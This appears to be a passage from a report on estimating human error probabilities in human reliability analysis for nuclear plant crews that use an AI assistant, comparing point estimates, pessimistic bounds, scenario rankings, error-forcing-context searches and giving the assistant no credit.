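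Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, found that teams sometimes reached similar human error probabilities for different reasons. One team might blame the diagnosis and another the action, and a plant would need a different remedy for each. The researchers wrote that such findings call into question the general reliability of the methods. A 2024 critique, *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, puts the spread of calculated and experimental results at close to three orders of magnitude and says that the depth of an analysis depends largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience.

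These weaknesses make it unfair to reject an HEP for assisted work only because it is imprecise, but they don't justify accepting an unsupported number. Researchers have at least tested the existing methods against licensed crews, and in the US study the methods mostly ranked the tasks correctly. No one appears to have tested any method's predictions for crews that use an assistant.

An assistant would also give analysts more to disagree about. Skogstad and colleagues note that most methods have fixed task types and context factors, which makes it difficult to include anything else. They suggest that analysts could count an AI system under the interface, complexity or training, but warn that nobody set the methods' values with AI in mind. In SPAR-H, this choice can affect the HEP more than the assistant's quality does. Suppose three analysts all think that an assistant makes diagnosis harder,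 but one rates complexity as moderate, another rates the interface as poor, and the third rates the interface as misleading. With every other factor nominal, their HEPs are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50.

Skogstad and colleagues prefer new task types and factors, or methods that simulate how an event develops. They consider it much easier to include AI when investigating a past event, because the analyst already knows what the system and the people did.

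### What each kind of result can support

An analyst who can't justify a precise HEP still has other ways to inform a decision:

| Option | Evidence it needs | Decision it can support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | Many representative runs with the same assistant | Whether the plant meets a numerical risk target | Small HEPs need thousands of runs |
| Pessimistic bound | Tests of the assistant and a defensible worst case for the crew | Whether the plant would still be safe enough if the assistant misled crews | May be too high to show any benefit |
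| Ranking of scenarios | Consistent judgements or tests across scenarios | Which uses to allow, restrict or test first | Even the lowest-ranked risk may be too high |
| Search for error-forcing contexts | Knowledge of the plant, the crew and the assistant | What to change in the display, training or rules | Cannot show that no dangerous context remains |
| No credit for the assistant | An HEP for unassisted crews and evidence that the assistant does no harm | Whether the plant is safe enough without any benefit from the assistant | Ignores harm unless the analyst adds it |

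A point estimate of human error probability is most defensible when failure is common. Testing twenty crews could give a useful estimate for a disguised rupture that about half of them fail to handle. Twenty crews are too few to distinguish an error probability of 0.01 from 0.001, so a plant should not use their results to claim that an assistant made a routine task ten times safer.

A pessimistic bound can be useful even if it is much higher than the analyst's best estimate. Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, recommends having a weaker "backup" claim in case the main claim is wrong. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that an HEP is no higher than 0.001 and knows nothing else about it. The average probability of failure could be as high as 0.9 x 0.001 + 0.1 x 1, or about 0.10. If separate evidence shows that the HEP can't exceed 0.05, the average can't exceed about 0.006.

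An analyst could assume that crews always fail when the assistant's advice is wrong and do no worse than unaided crews when it is right. The human error probability (HEP) then can't exceed the unaided HEP plus the share of advice that is wrong. If the unaided HEP is 0.05 and the assistant correctly answers 300 independent, representative questions about the event, the bound is about 0.06. This could support allowing the assistant if the plant can tolerate an HEP of 0.06, but it doesn't show that the assistant helps.

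Ranking tasks by likelihood of error requires less precise data than estimating a probability for each one. A plant could use a ranking to choose which events to simulate first, or to allow the assistant for document searches before allowing it for advice during accidents. But in the international study, many teams' human error probabilities (HEPs) did not put the tasks in the order of difficulty that the crews experienced, so a plant should check at least the highest- and lowest-ranked scenarios in a simulator.

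A search for error-forcing contexts can be useful after a few runs, because a single failure can reveal a problem that designers can fix, such as a display that doesn't show the generator's name beside each valve. However, the search can't show that the remaining risk is low. This option comes closest to the recommendation in ONR's review of computer interfaces, which emphasized finding and reducing errors over estimating their probability.

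Giving the assistant no credit means using the unassisted human error probability (HEP) in the risk model even though crews have the assistant. This avoids claiming an unproven benefit, but it is cautious only if the assistant doesn't make crews perform worse. The assistant raises the HEP if it is wrong more often than the break-even share, and the unassisted HEP may also rise as crews lose practice. A plant that takes no credit should therefore use a recent measurement of unassisted performance and add a pessimistic allowance for wrong advice.
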